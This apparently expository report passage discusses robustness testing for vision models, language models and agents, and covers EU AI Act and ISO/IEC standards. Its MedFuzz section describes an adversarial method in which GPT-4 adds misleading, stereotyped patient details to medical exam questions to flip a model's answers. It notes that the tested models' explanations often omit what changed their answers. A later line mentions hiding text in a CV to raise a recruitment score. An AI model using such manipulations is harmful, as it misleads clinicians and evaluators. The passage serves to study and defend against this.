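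Training on the listed perturbations can be appropriate when the list covers the conditions the system will face in use. If a factory camera encounters only two kinds of blur and the list contains both, a system tuned to them is what the factory needs. Networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on particular distortions outperformed people on those distortions. Tuning is a problem when the list stands for a wider range of conditions, because the score then overstates how well the system handles the rest. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on ImageNet-C's corruptions for this reason.

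Research gives developers little guidance on how to use such measurements during development. Of the 74 papers that Roth and colleagues examined, 59 made no recommendation. Four left the decision to an expert, three suggested using the results for debugging, and only one gave concrete advice on how to obtain a better system overall. A requirement can at least state that any change made to pass the perturbation test must not reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs or on a separate set of inputs from real use.

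### Models trained on very large datasets

The networks in these comparisons date from 2021 or earlier, so their error rates do not apply to current vision or vision-language models. The approach to training has changed less, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant way to improve robustness to corruptions.

Larger training sets make the old comparisons harder to repeat because a condition meant to be new may already be in the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tested networks on paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of objects. Training on about a billion Instagram images reduced one network's error rate from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram contains many such renditions, so the network may have learned from similar pictures. Training another network on 14 million ImageNet images reduced its error rate only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

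The improvement is real for a user who needs to classify cartoons, wherever it came from, but a good score on cartoons gives a tester only weak evidence about conditions that are rare on the internet, such as the view through a scratched factory lens. More training data does not always help. One model in the study by Taori and colleagues was trained on 300 million images and had an effective robustness slightly below zero.

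### Undisclosed and rotating perturbations

Keeping the test perturbations secret is one way to prevent tuning to them. Mintun and colleagues, like Gilmer and colleagues, propose keeping some perturbations for the final test, because a list of corruptions is like a very small dataset. ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, and some training methods combine only about ten basic image changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur, but Mintun and colleagues consider these too similar to the original 15 to serve as a separate check.

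The tester also has to draw enough perturbations. Suppose a secret pool contains 40, and a system fails on ten of them. A random draw of five would miss all ten failures 22% of the time, and a draw of ten 3.5% of the time. If the ten failures make up one whole category, such as spatial changes, a tester who draws at least one perturbation from every category is certain to find the weakness. Laugros and colleagues' categories are useful for this.

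If the test perturbations are secret, developers cannot design for them and may reasonably object to failing on a change that never occurs in the product's domain. Some corruptions in the second benchmark by Mintun and colleagues, such as checkerboard patterns and sparkles, are useful for research but would be strange in a contract for a road-sign reader. A reasonable compromise is to publish the categories and the permitted strengths but keep the exact transformations and images secret. For example, a contract could specify "water on the windscreen, covering up to 5% of the image" without revealing where the drops will be.

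Rotating the list of perturbations limits what developers can learn about the test by taking it repeatedly, a risk that also arises when held-out data is reused. But a new list may be easier or harder than the old one, so a score could change even if the system hasn't. Testers can control for this as Mintun and colleagues did, by adjusting the strengths of the perturbations until a fixed reference network makes about as many errors on both lists. They should also repeat some of the old perturbations. Otherwise, a new version of the system could lose abilities that an earlier version had, and no one would notice.

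Neither method can add a condition that the tester has not imagined, but a modest sample of real data can help. With 1,000 real blurry photographs, the standard error of an error rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points. This is small enough to confirm the seven-point improvement from AugMix and DeepAugment together, but too large to distinguish AugMix alone, at 54.4%, from DeepAugment alone, at 54.2%. A tester who has checked a simulated blur against such a sample can use the simulation with more confidence on similar systems.

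### Monitoring after release

Even carefully modelled test perturbations may differ from those a system encounters in operation, as Scher and Trügler warn. Testers can check for such differences by monitoring the system in use, and some warning signs can be detected without labelled data.

Suppose an eye-disease system rejects 3% of images during development, and the clinic agrees to investigate if it rejects eight or more of the first 100. If the true rate is still 3%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. If poor lighting has raised the rate to 20%, an alarm is almost certain, so the clinic could discover the problem within its first 100 images.

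Wrong answers are harder to detect because someone has to find out the right ones. If a programme sends only flagged patients to a specialist, its staff will find false alarms but not missed disease. They also need to check a random sample of the patients the system cleared. If the system missed disease in 1% of those patients, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Rare conditions take longer to appear, and the system may handle a single case correctly.

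When monitoring finds a failure, the overlap measure from Laugros and colleagues can help engineers decide whether to add a new entry to the list. If training on existing entries already improves performance on a simulation of the new condition, the system may only need stronger versions of those entries. If the overlap is close to zero, the list doesn't cover the condition. Engineers should also check the simulation against the real failures, since an entry based on a poor simulation would not cover them.

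Monitoring detects problems only after the system has encountered them, which may be too late if a single error can blind or kill someone. The Thai trial reduced this risk by having regional retina specialists review every image while the system gave its results in real time. Full review is expensive, but it protects patients and produces labels for the cases the system cleared as well as those it flagged. A programme could start with full review, reduce it to a random sample once the failure rate is low enough, and return to full review when it introduces a new camera or opens a clinic in a different region.

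## Requirements for language models and agents

The classifiers discussed so far mostly choose from a fixed set of answers. A large language model instead generates text in response to a written input, called a prompt. People can word the same request in many ways, as can the model with a correct answer. The model may also answer the same prompt differently on different runs. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a booking system, so its output is a series of actions. A robustness requirement for these systems has to state which prompts and which outputs count as equivalent, and how much the output may vary between runs on the same prompt.

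### The effect of small changes to a prompt

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues studied changes to prompt formatting that should make no difference. Their method, FormatSpread, varies only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and measures how much the results vary (*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, 2026). According to *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), formatting alone can change accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points on some tests. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still found shifts of 30 points from changing the separator between the examples in a prompt.

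Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested more recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging change in each group:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
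| Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Formatting now matters much less for the two commercial models than for the small open model, but typing errors still affect all three. The low figures for paraphrase may understate its effect, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. Other figures may be too high, because GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and because choosing the most damaging change in each group also counts some random variation as damage.

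Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude's average loss under three changes to words, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Combining changes caused larger losses, up to about 45% for one small model, Qwen3-8B.

Some behaviour is more stable under rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on questions about what to protect first, such as a painting or a dog left out in the rain. None showed a statistically reliable change across 262 reworded questions, each run four times.

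### Checking that the right answer is still right

The usual reason for expecting the right answer to stay the same differs between perturbation classes, and each has exceptions:

| Change | Why the right answer should stay the same | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | A reader can still work out every word | "15 mg" becomes "51 mg" |
| Paraphrase | The facts and the request are the same | A preference becomes a condition |
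| Formatting | Spaces and capitals carry no meaning | Indentation in Python code |
| Order of options | The correct option moves but its content stays the same | "All of the above" |
| Irrelevant details | An expert gives the same answer without them | A family history of the disease |
| Language or dialect | Fluent speakers understand the same request | A literal German translation of "half eight" turns 8:30 into 7:30 |
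| Slow or failing tool | The user still wants the same result | The tool never recovers, so the agent should report the problem |
| Altered web page or data format | The page contains the same information | 04/05/2026 could be in April or May |

Romanou and colleagues accepted a change if the expected answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to answer it. A language model checked 100 examples of each change on each test, and three experts checked 35 examples of each of the riskiest changes. The changes kept all crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* applied a stricter rule, dropping a paraphrase if either of two judges objected to it.

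A paraphrase can also make a task easier or harder without changing the answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase that mentions France and Paris gives away two of the steps. In another example, the paraphrase turns a traveller's preference for leaving after 11 a.m. into a requirement. If the only flight left at 10:30, an agent might reasonably book it under the original wording but not under the paraphrase.

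Changing the order of options exposes systems that respond to position instead of content. An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, since withdrawn, always put the better of two answers first, so a model that always chose "A" looked perfect.

Fluent speakers should write or check the test prompts for each language and dialect. The domain of use determines whether a dialect belongs in the test, as with Austrian German in the 2025 ISO/IEC draft.

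### Deciding whether two answers are the same

The simplest method is exact match, which compares the text character by character. It is cheap and repeatable, but it treats "B" and "The answer is B" as different. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring of this kind accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (They give the remaining range as 17 points, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation cannot differ by more than about 2.5, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

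Hua and colleagues have shown that average scores are more stable than many researchers believed, but models would still often fail an invariance requirement that covers every wording. In their check by human graders, Gemma-2 was right under some versions of the instructions and wrong under others for 7 of 50 sampled science questions. Across all six benchmarks, this happened for 27% of the sampled questions. Average accuracy can stay almost constant despite these changes because gains and losses cancel out.

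A second method extracts only the final answer, such as a number or a level of urgency. This avoids false alarms caused by differences in wording. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues found that careful rules for recognising equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as those from a model judge. But the method misses differences outside the final answer. Two replies might both tell a patient to see a doctor tomorrow, while only one also tells them to double a dose. With agents, a test that looks only at the final state of a database can miss that the agent skipped an identity check.

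Models used as judges can compare whole replies, but their verdicts also depend on the wording of their instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items under two instructions with the same meaning. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge preferred the same answer under both instructions for eight of ten questions, and another for seven. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing the format of the instructions shifted one judge's scores by more than five points, while changing the randomness setting shifted them by at most 0.6. The format had a different effect with a second pair of models.

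These errors are manageable if the judge has a known correct answer to compare with. Hua and colleagues found that model judges given such an answer agreed closely with the majority of human graders. A requirement should still fix the judge's model version and instructions, and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

### Subtracting the variation between identical runs

If a reworded prompt produces a different answer, the original prompt might have done so too on a second run. To separate the two effects, a tester can run each version twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant sorts 500 patient messages into urgent and not urgent:

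| Pair of runs | Different results |
|---|---|
| Original and original | 15 (3%) |
| Reworded and reworded | 25 (5%) |
| Original and reworded | 45 (9%) |

variation between identical runs = (3% + 5%) / 2 = 4%

effect of rewording = 9% − 4% = 5 percentage points

Bellibatlu and colleagues use the same design, but measure agreement instead of disagreement. They warn that subtraction can make an unstable system look robust. To see why, let p be the probability that the assistant answers "urgent" to a given message and q the probability for the reworded version. The subtraction gives, on average, (p − q)². If rewording lowers the probability from 100% to 90%, one patient in ten gets a different result, but the calculated effect is only one percentage point. Two runs on the reworded version disagree 18% of the time, and subtraction removes part of this disagreement as background noise even though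 the rewording caused it.

Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results from judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time, because inconsistency can make a judge seem less sensitive to wording. One judge seemed less sensitive inside an agent program than through a direct connection, but only because it had become so inconsistent.

A requirement should therefore limit the total, 9% in this example, because a patient who gets the wrong result is no better off if chance caused it. The subtracted figure is more useful to developers, who need repeated runs to tell whether to work on wording or on randomness. Romanou and colleagues estimate that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variation in a model's results, but they ran each prompt once, so this is an upper bound.

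Turning off random sampling does not remove the variation between runs. Rabanser and colleagues turned it off wherever the models allowed and still found differences, which can come from rounding and from how busy the servers are. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) also removed the effect of server load. This raised the share of tasks that two agents completed in all three runs, but lowered it for a third agent from 22% to 17%.

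### Agents under repeated and altered conditions

An agent's average success rate says little about whether it will succeed every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop computer tasks. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, are all successes is:

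C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of a task, the chance that three runs picked at random from those ten all succeed is 47%. The average of this chance over all tasks is called pass^k, where k is the number of runs picked. It suits an agent that has to repeat the same job without supervision.

The same team tested whether cosmetic changes to the computer's environment mattered. They compared three runs in one environment with a set made up of one of those runs and two runs in altered environments, so both figures include ordinary variation between runs:

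| Model | All three succeed, same environment | All three succeed, altered environments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Only the drop for Claude was statistically significant, and Kimi's consistency was already low. Clearer instructions had a larger effect. When the team rewrote the tasks to define success explicitly, the figure rose to 57.6% for GPT-5 and 67.3% for Claude. Some apparent unreliability therefore came from tasks with more than one reasonable interpretation, so a requirement should specify whether an agent may ask the user for clarification.

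Rabanser and colleagues ran a broader test on 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web searches and work with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, then tried paraphrases, tool failures, and changes to data formats and web pages. Their robustness score is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. Like a limit on the performance drop, this score does not set a minimum accuracy.

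Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved only a little, especially on GAIA. Paraphrases barely affected most of the leading models on the airline tasks but made several do much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline system allows few valid actions, so a slight misunderstanding does limited damage. On the open web, a slight misunderstanding can lead an agent to take completely different steps.

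Most models coped well with failing tools, but the test may have been mild. It disturbed 20% of tool calls, but in the published outline of the code, the test program itself then makes three recovery attempts, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see an error in about 2% of calls. A requirement for failing tools should specify how many errors reach the agent. The number of tasks also matters, because even completing all 26 airline tasks would rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

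### Misleading details about patients

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) tested whether misleading details could change a model's answers to 1,181 questions based on the American medical licensing exam. Whenever a model answered correctly, GPT-4 added details about the patient that might suggest a wrong answer through stereotypes or medical misconceptions. GPT-4 was instructed to keep the right answer the same. It had up to five attempts and could read the model's reasoning and confidence after each one.

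One question describes a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added that his immigrant parents relied on herbal remedies and often took him to hospital for minor complaints, and the model being tested changed its answer to another blood disorder. GPT-4 also added a family history of a third inherited blood disorder, which is medical evidence rather than a stereotype. The blood test in the question still points to sickle cell disease, but a doctor would need to confirm this. The doctors on the team reviewed only ten highly ranked cases from one run, so for most questions the only safeguard was the instruction to GPT-4.

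Accuracy fell with each attempt, though by less each time. After five attempts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were still comparable with the human average of 76.6%. When an attack on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 succeeded, the model's explanation mentioned none of the added details in 10–20% of cases, so a doctor reading it would not have seen what changed the answer.

Chance probably contributed to the fall in accuracy. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 41% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in five attempts, even if nobody alters the question. Ness and colleagues tested for this in a few selected cases by comparing each attack with 30 harmless edits of similar length and structure. In the sickle cell case, no harmless edit had as large an effect as the attack. The other p-values they report range from 0.1 to 0.63, so those attacks may have succeeded by chance.

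Later results are mixed. In *Brittlebench*, added context that no attacker had tailored to each question lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 1.6 points and GPT-5's by 4.8, though on general rather than medical tests. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites research in which larger models were comparatively robust, but also a study in which even strong models did substantially worse under the least favourable wording, which was often unpredictable. A medical requirement should therefore set separate limits for ordinary irrelevant details and for those a tester has searched for to make the model fail.

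### One model with many uses

Unlike a road-sign classifier, a language model can do many different tasks, such as drafting poems, writing software and answering patients' questions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why such a system has no single failure rate. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Applying this definition requires specifying what counts as failure, the distribution of tasks the system will face and its operating conditions. For a general-purpose agent, nobody can specify these until someone decides what the agent will be used for.

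The desired behaviour also varies. Software developers may want identical results from identical instructions, while someone looking for ideas wants variety. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. This supports Tamponi and colleagues' view that tests and thresholds must depend on the use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) takes this approach. It has testers set minimum results before the runs and report each measure separately rather than as one combined score.

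There is still a good case for placing requirements on the model's developer. A clinic cannot retrain the model it rents, and a weakness to typing errors will affect every product built on that model. The developer can test for this weakness once, on a much larger scale than any clinic could. General measures already exist. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that a fixed set of paraphrases gives a figure that testers can compute once and use anywhere. Rabanser and colleagues hope that developers will publish reliability results alongside accuracy and that regulators will get auditable criteria, although their example of a minimum threshold concerns an organisation deploying an agent.

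The evidence supports requiring robustness to be measured and published more than it supports a universal pass mark, because one overall score would hide differences that matter to a buyer. The same models can look robust on airline tasks and fragile on web research. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 handled extra characters around the prompt better than Claude, but Claude handled paraphrases much better. Among six open models, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

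A developer could instead report results from repeated runs for each perturbation class and tell customers when the model changes. Even a change in numerical precision can affect robustness, and the ISO/IEC draft recommends checking for this. The organisation that deploys the model would still have to test the finished product, because its own instructions, tools and users can introduce failures that the developer never saw.

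### An example: a triage assistant

The following requirement is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. It concerns an assistant that sorts messages to a clinic by urgency.

- **Domain of use:** Adult patients of the clinic write in English about a new symptom. The assistant marks each message as "emergency", "same day" or "routine" and adds brief advice. A nurse reads every message that it does not mark as an emergency within an hour.
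- **Held-out data:** The test uses 400 emergencies and 1,000 other messages, each from a different patient. Three clinicians agree on the right level without seeing the assistant's output.
- **Performance threshold:** With 95% confidence, the assistant recognises more than 95% of emergencies, which means missing at most 12 of the 400. It marks fewer than 20% of the other messages as emergencies, and this limit also applies to altered messages.
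- **Permitted violation rate:** With 95% confidence, each perturbation class in the table below lowers the assigned urgency of fewer than 3% of emergencies, which means at most 6 of the 400. This figure includes variation between runs.
- **Repeated runs:** When testers send the same emergency twice, the second result is less urgent in fewer than 2% of cases, which means at most 3 of the 400.
- **Sameness of output:** A program compares the levels by exact match. Two clinicians read the advice in 200 pairs of replies, and the assistant fails if any advice could delay emergency care.
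- **Consequence:** If the assistant misses any limit, nurses continue to sort the messages themselves. The clinic repeats the test whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

| Perturbation class | Permitted changes |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | Up to three per message, but none in numbers or names of medicines |
| Paraphrase | The same facts in another order and style, written by volunteers |
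| Formatting | No capitals, punctuation or line breaks |
| Irrelevant details | Two sentences that have no bearing on urgency |
| Dialect and second-language English | Versions by speakers from the clinic's area |
| Patient records unavailable | An error or a 30-second delay; handing over to a nurse at once is acceptable |

Before the test, a clinician confirms that each altered message is as urgent as the original. The order of options is not on the list because patients do not choose from options.

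The violation test is strict for its sample size. An assistant with a true violation rate of 1% would pass it for any one class about 89% of the time, but if the results were independent, it would pass for all six only about half the time. With 800 emergencies, it would pass for all six about 95% of the time. A small clinic may take years to collect that many, so several clinics with similar patients might have to pool their data.

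## What law and standards ask for

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of "high-risk" AI systems must meet the robustness requirement in Article 15. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or grading students. Annex I lists laws on regulated products, such as medical devices, and covers AI that is such a product or helps to keep one safe. The Act leaves the technical detail of the robustness requirement to standards that are mostly unfinished.

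### Article 15

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this resilience with backups or fail-safe plans as well as with a better model.

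This gives only two of the four parts that Freiesleben and Grote identify: what should stay stable and, roughly, what might change. It doesn't give a range of changes or a tolerance. "As resilient as possible" is also hard to apply, because a developer could nearly always make a system slightly more resilient by spending more money.

Article 15 is vague for a good reason. It covers both software that marks exams and software that guides a surgical robot, and any single accuracy figure would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Instead of setting values, it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

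The article is more concrete about disclosure, requiring developers to state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires them to state the level of robustness they have tested. Buyers can therefore at least judge whether the published figures suit the intended use, though the law sets no minimum.

Article 15 treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity matter. If a recruitment tool misreads a CV because of its unusual layout, that is a robustness problem, but text that an applicant hides in the file to raise the score falls under the paragraph on cybersecurity, which mentions adversarial examples by name. The ISO/IEC draft on neural networks, by contrast, counts resistance to adversarial examples as part of robustness. A developer who looks only for rules labelled "robustness" could therefore miss the legal requirements on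 deliberate attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, reports that developers got 16 more months for Annex III uses, until 2 December 2027, and 12 more for Annex I products, until 2 August 2028. The basic duty to reach an appropriate level has the same wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, which comes from a version of the Act with the new dates.

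In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers gave late standards as one of their reasons. Standards matter because of the presumption of conformity. If the EU has published a "harmonised" standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the matching part of the Act. Companies don't have to use the standard, but those that don't must justify their level of robustness themselves. A private certificate such as TÜV AUSTRIA's may help them do this, but it does not create the presumption.

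The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). When the briefing was last updated, in October 2026, the Official Journal contained one harmonised standard for the Act, which covered quality management and not robustness.

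### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The most detailed standards on robustness come from the international bodies ISO and IEC. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers only neural networks and has three parts.

Part 1, listed in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021* (2021), is a 31-page technical report. It surveys statistical methods, which measure performance on data; formal methods, which try to prove properties; and empirical methods, which rely on experiments and expert judgement. CEN and CENELEC have adopted it, but that does not by itself make it a harmonised standard, although Tamponi and colleagues call it one. The Commission's Joint Research Centre notes in its 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, that a document containing only guidance cannot support the presumption of conformity.

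Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which can produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023*, 2023). The contents list published by ISO (2023) names four properties to check: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Stability and sensitivity limit how the output may respond to a changed input. Relevance concerns which parts of the input influenced the output. Reachability concerns whether a system that acts repeatedly, such as a controller, can reach a specified state.

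Part 3 covers statistical methods and comes closest to the requirements in the earlier examples. The December 2025 draft from ISO has two main tests, and a system passes either one if the measured figure is below a threshold:

- **Performance drop:** Testers measure performance under expected and unexpected conditions and subtract one from the other. The draft considers this especially useful for conditions outside the domain of use.
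- **Failure rate:** Testers apply a change that they understand well enough to model, and count how often the system responds wrongly. This is especially useful inside the domain.

The same system can pass one test and fail the other, as in the earlier example of dimmed images, where corrected answers offset most of the new errors.

A company could exploit this by publishing only the result it likes. The draft makes that harder by requiring the organisation to document the property, and to set and justify the threshold, before the assessment. The threshold must take into account the task, the domain, the particular use and existing good practice.

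The draft sets no values for these thresholds, which is understandable because it covers everything from speech to sensor readings. As a result, one company could allow a drop of two points and another a drop of 20 for similar products, and both could follow the procedure if they documented their reasons. A reviewer could reject a weak justification, but the draft gives little guidance on which justifications are weak.

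Its rules on data are more specific. To measure the performance drop, testers can use two separate datasets, such as clean recordings from one hospital and noisy ones from another, but the main difference between the sets must be the condition under test. If the second hospital also has older patients, part of the drop may come from age instead of noise. To measure the failure rate, testers more often use pairs that differ only in that condition, which avoids this problem.

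The draft also says that testers should use the published methods for some newer measures only to compare models, not to declare a single model robust. One of these measures estimates the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, and another measures how sharply a network's outputs curve.

After release, the organisation must regularly collect data that represent actual use and test the system against the original thresholds. Riskier systems need more frequent tests. If a system keeps learning, testers must check it on both new and old data. A diagnostic system, for example, could adapt to this year's patients and get worse at diagnosing patients like last year's.

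Part 3 was still a draft in the latest listings. Greece collected comments on the ISO draft until 27 March 2026, and the international vote closed on 28 April, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for the ISO document. ISO still described it as under development in June, and the European site StandICT.eu listed the ISO text as a draft in September. Even if published, the standard would create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act only if the European bodies adopted it and the Commission accepted it and published a reference to it.

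### The missing European standard

CEN and CENELEC planned to support Article 15 with EN 18229, a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. As of May 2025, part 2 was to cover accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry by the German standards institute DIN, describes planned general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular fields.

That plan has changed. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the AI standards sooner, which they announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). By July 2026, part 2 was about transparency, and a Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), showed no part on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026, separate projects began for DIN's planned part 4 (accuracy) and part 5 (robustness).

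| Part of EN 18229 | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Under development in July 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft due in January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Public comments closed in Germany on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |

The change of plan is easy to miss because, in November 2026, DIN still listed part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below it described a document about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the new title. Companies waiting for the January draft to learn about robustness probably won't find what they need in it.

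Separating accuracy from robustness is reasonable. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, shows that the Commission's request had listed them as two items. The timing is a bigger concern, because the robustness project began just under 16 months before the duties for Annex III uses take effect. In that time, experts have to write a draft, collect comments, agree on a final text and get the Commission to accept it. Developers then need time to apply it.

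European standards take six years on average to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed reducing this to four. Its proposal would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications" in place of standards that are not ready. These could fill the gap, but the proposal is not yet law.

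Speed can also conflict with openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards. Outsiders have good reason to want access to the work on robustness, because people who will live with the errors of a recruitment or credit system have as much interest in how much error a standard allows as the companies that build the system.

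### General or sector-specific standards

The new accuracy part is "not specific to any particular sector", according to the scope published in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. This follows the JRC's 2024 recommendation that a small number of general standards contain the core requirements, with additions for particular sectors or types of system only when necessary.

The JRC favors a general standard partly for a practical reason: nobody can specify the right metric, threshold and test for every high-risk system. A general standard can set criteria for choosing them and require developers to show that their choices are appropriate and effective. The JRC also warns that too many requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they were abstract, and it wants to limit the burden on small companies. A company that sells both exam software and recruitment software would benefit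 from one set of rules.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can be precise enough. They think the JRC is asking for documents that are both generic and sensitive to context, which they call "a hardly feasible ambition". If a standard only requires developers to choose suitable perturbations, two developers of the same kind of product can choose different ones, each picking those its product handles well. They also point out that the Commission's request to the standards bodies allows specifications for particular domains. Where a standard cannot cover each purpose, the Commission asks for a range of technical options with guidance on using them.

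Under their alternative, general standards would define shared terms and principles. Below them, each domain would have its own list of perturbations, organised by use, data type and model type, with the causes of each perturbation and ways to reduce its effects. A list for tissue slides, for example, could include differences in staining between laboratories. The European standards bodies would also maintain an online collection of recommended tests, thresholds and benchmarks. Developers could propose new methods and share their experience, but these contributions would count only as information until the next official update.

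This would give developers much more help with the hardest step, choosing perturbations. It would also make it more obvious when a developer had left out an inconvenient one. But it has costs that the proposal does not fully address:

- **Time:** The standards bodies have not yet finished one general standard on robustness. Dozens of lists would need many more experts.
- **False completeness:** Tamponi and colleagues want an exhaustive list for each domain, but concede that nobody can identify all possible risks. A developer might test everything on the list and stop looking.
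- **Influence:** The companies that know most about testing a product also sell it. They might propose tests that their own products pass.
- **Boundaries:** A language model that helps a hospital to recruit nurses could fall under the lists for health care, employment and language software.

Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain, but argue that sector standards need not fragment the rules if they build on general ones. The JRC expects general standards to come with guidance for specific contexts. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether sector rules should be the norm or the exception.

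The JRC's goal also looks more achievable if a general standard is precise about procedure. For any product, the standard could require developers to publish their thresholds and perturbations, report the sample size, and show with 95% confidence that each limit is met. The ISO/IEC draft does not go this far, though its general scope would allow it. A general standard cannot set product-specific requirements, such as testing X-ray readers on images from other scanners. Those fit better in sector documents, which could start with the few domains where errors do the most harm.

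### Aviation and medical devices

Aviation and medicine had strict safety rules long before the AI Act, so they are a useful check on what sector rules can add.

Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in certified aircraft. Aviation law covers these aircraft, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules. The 2026 amendment also changed the civil aviation regulation and moved machinery to the same part of Annex I as aircraft, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. For products that remain directly under the Act, such as medical devices, the Commission may now limit specific duties under the Act if the product's own law protects people equally well.

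The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The agency asks applicants to define the model's operational design domain, then verify that the model is stable under small changes to its inputs across the whole domain and robust in adverse conditions. EASA uses separate terms and tests for ordinary variation (stability) and for unusual or hostile conditions (robustness).

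Unlike Article 15, aviation rules set numerical limits, though for aircraft functions rather than models. A failure that could destroy a large aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot demonstrate this, because it would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers therefore rely on backups and strict control of software development. As Pai's example of no-entry signs showed, it is hard to turn a limit for the whole aircraft into one for a neural network.

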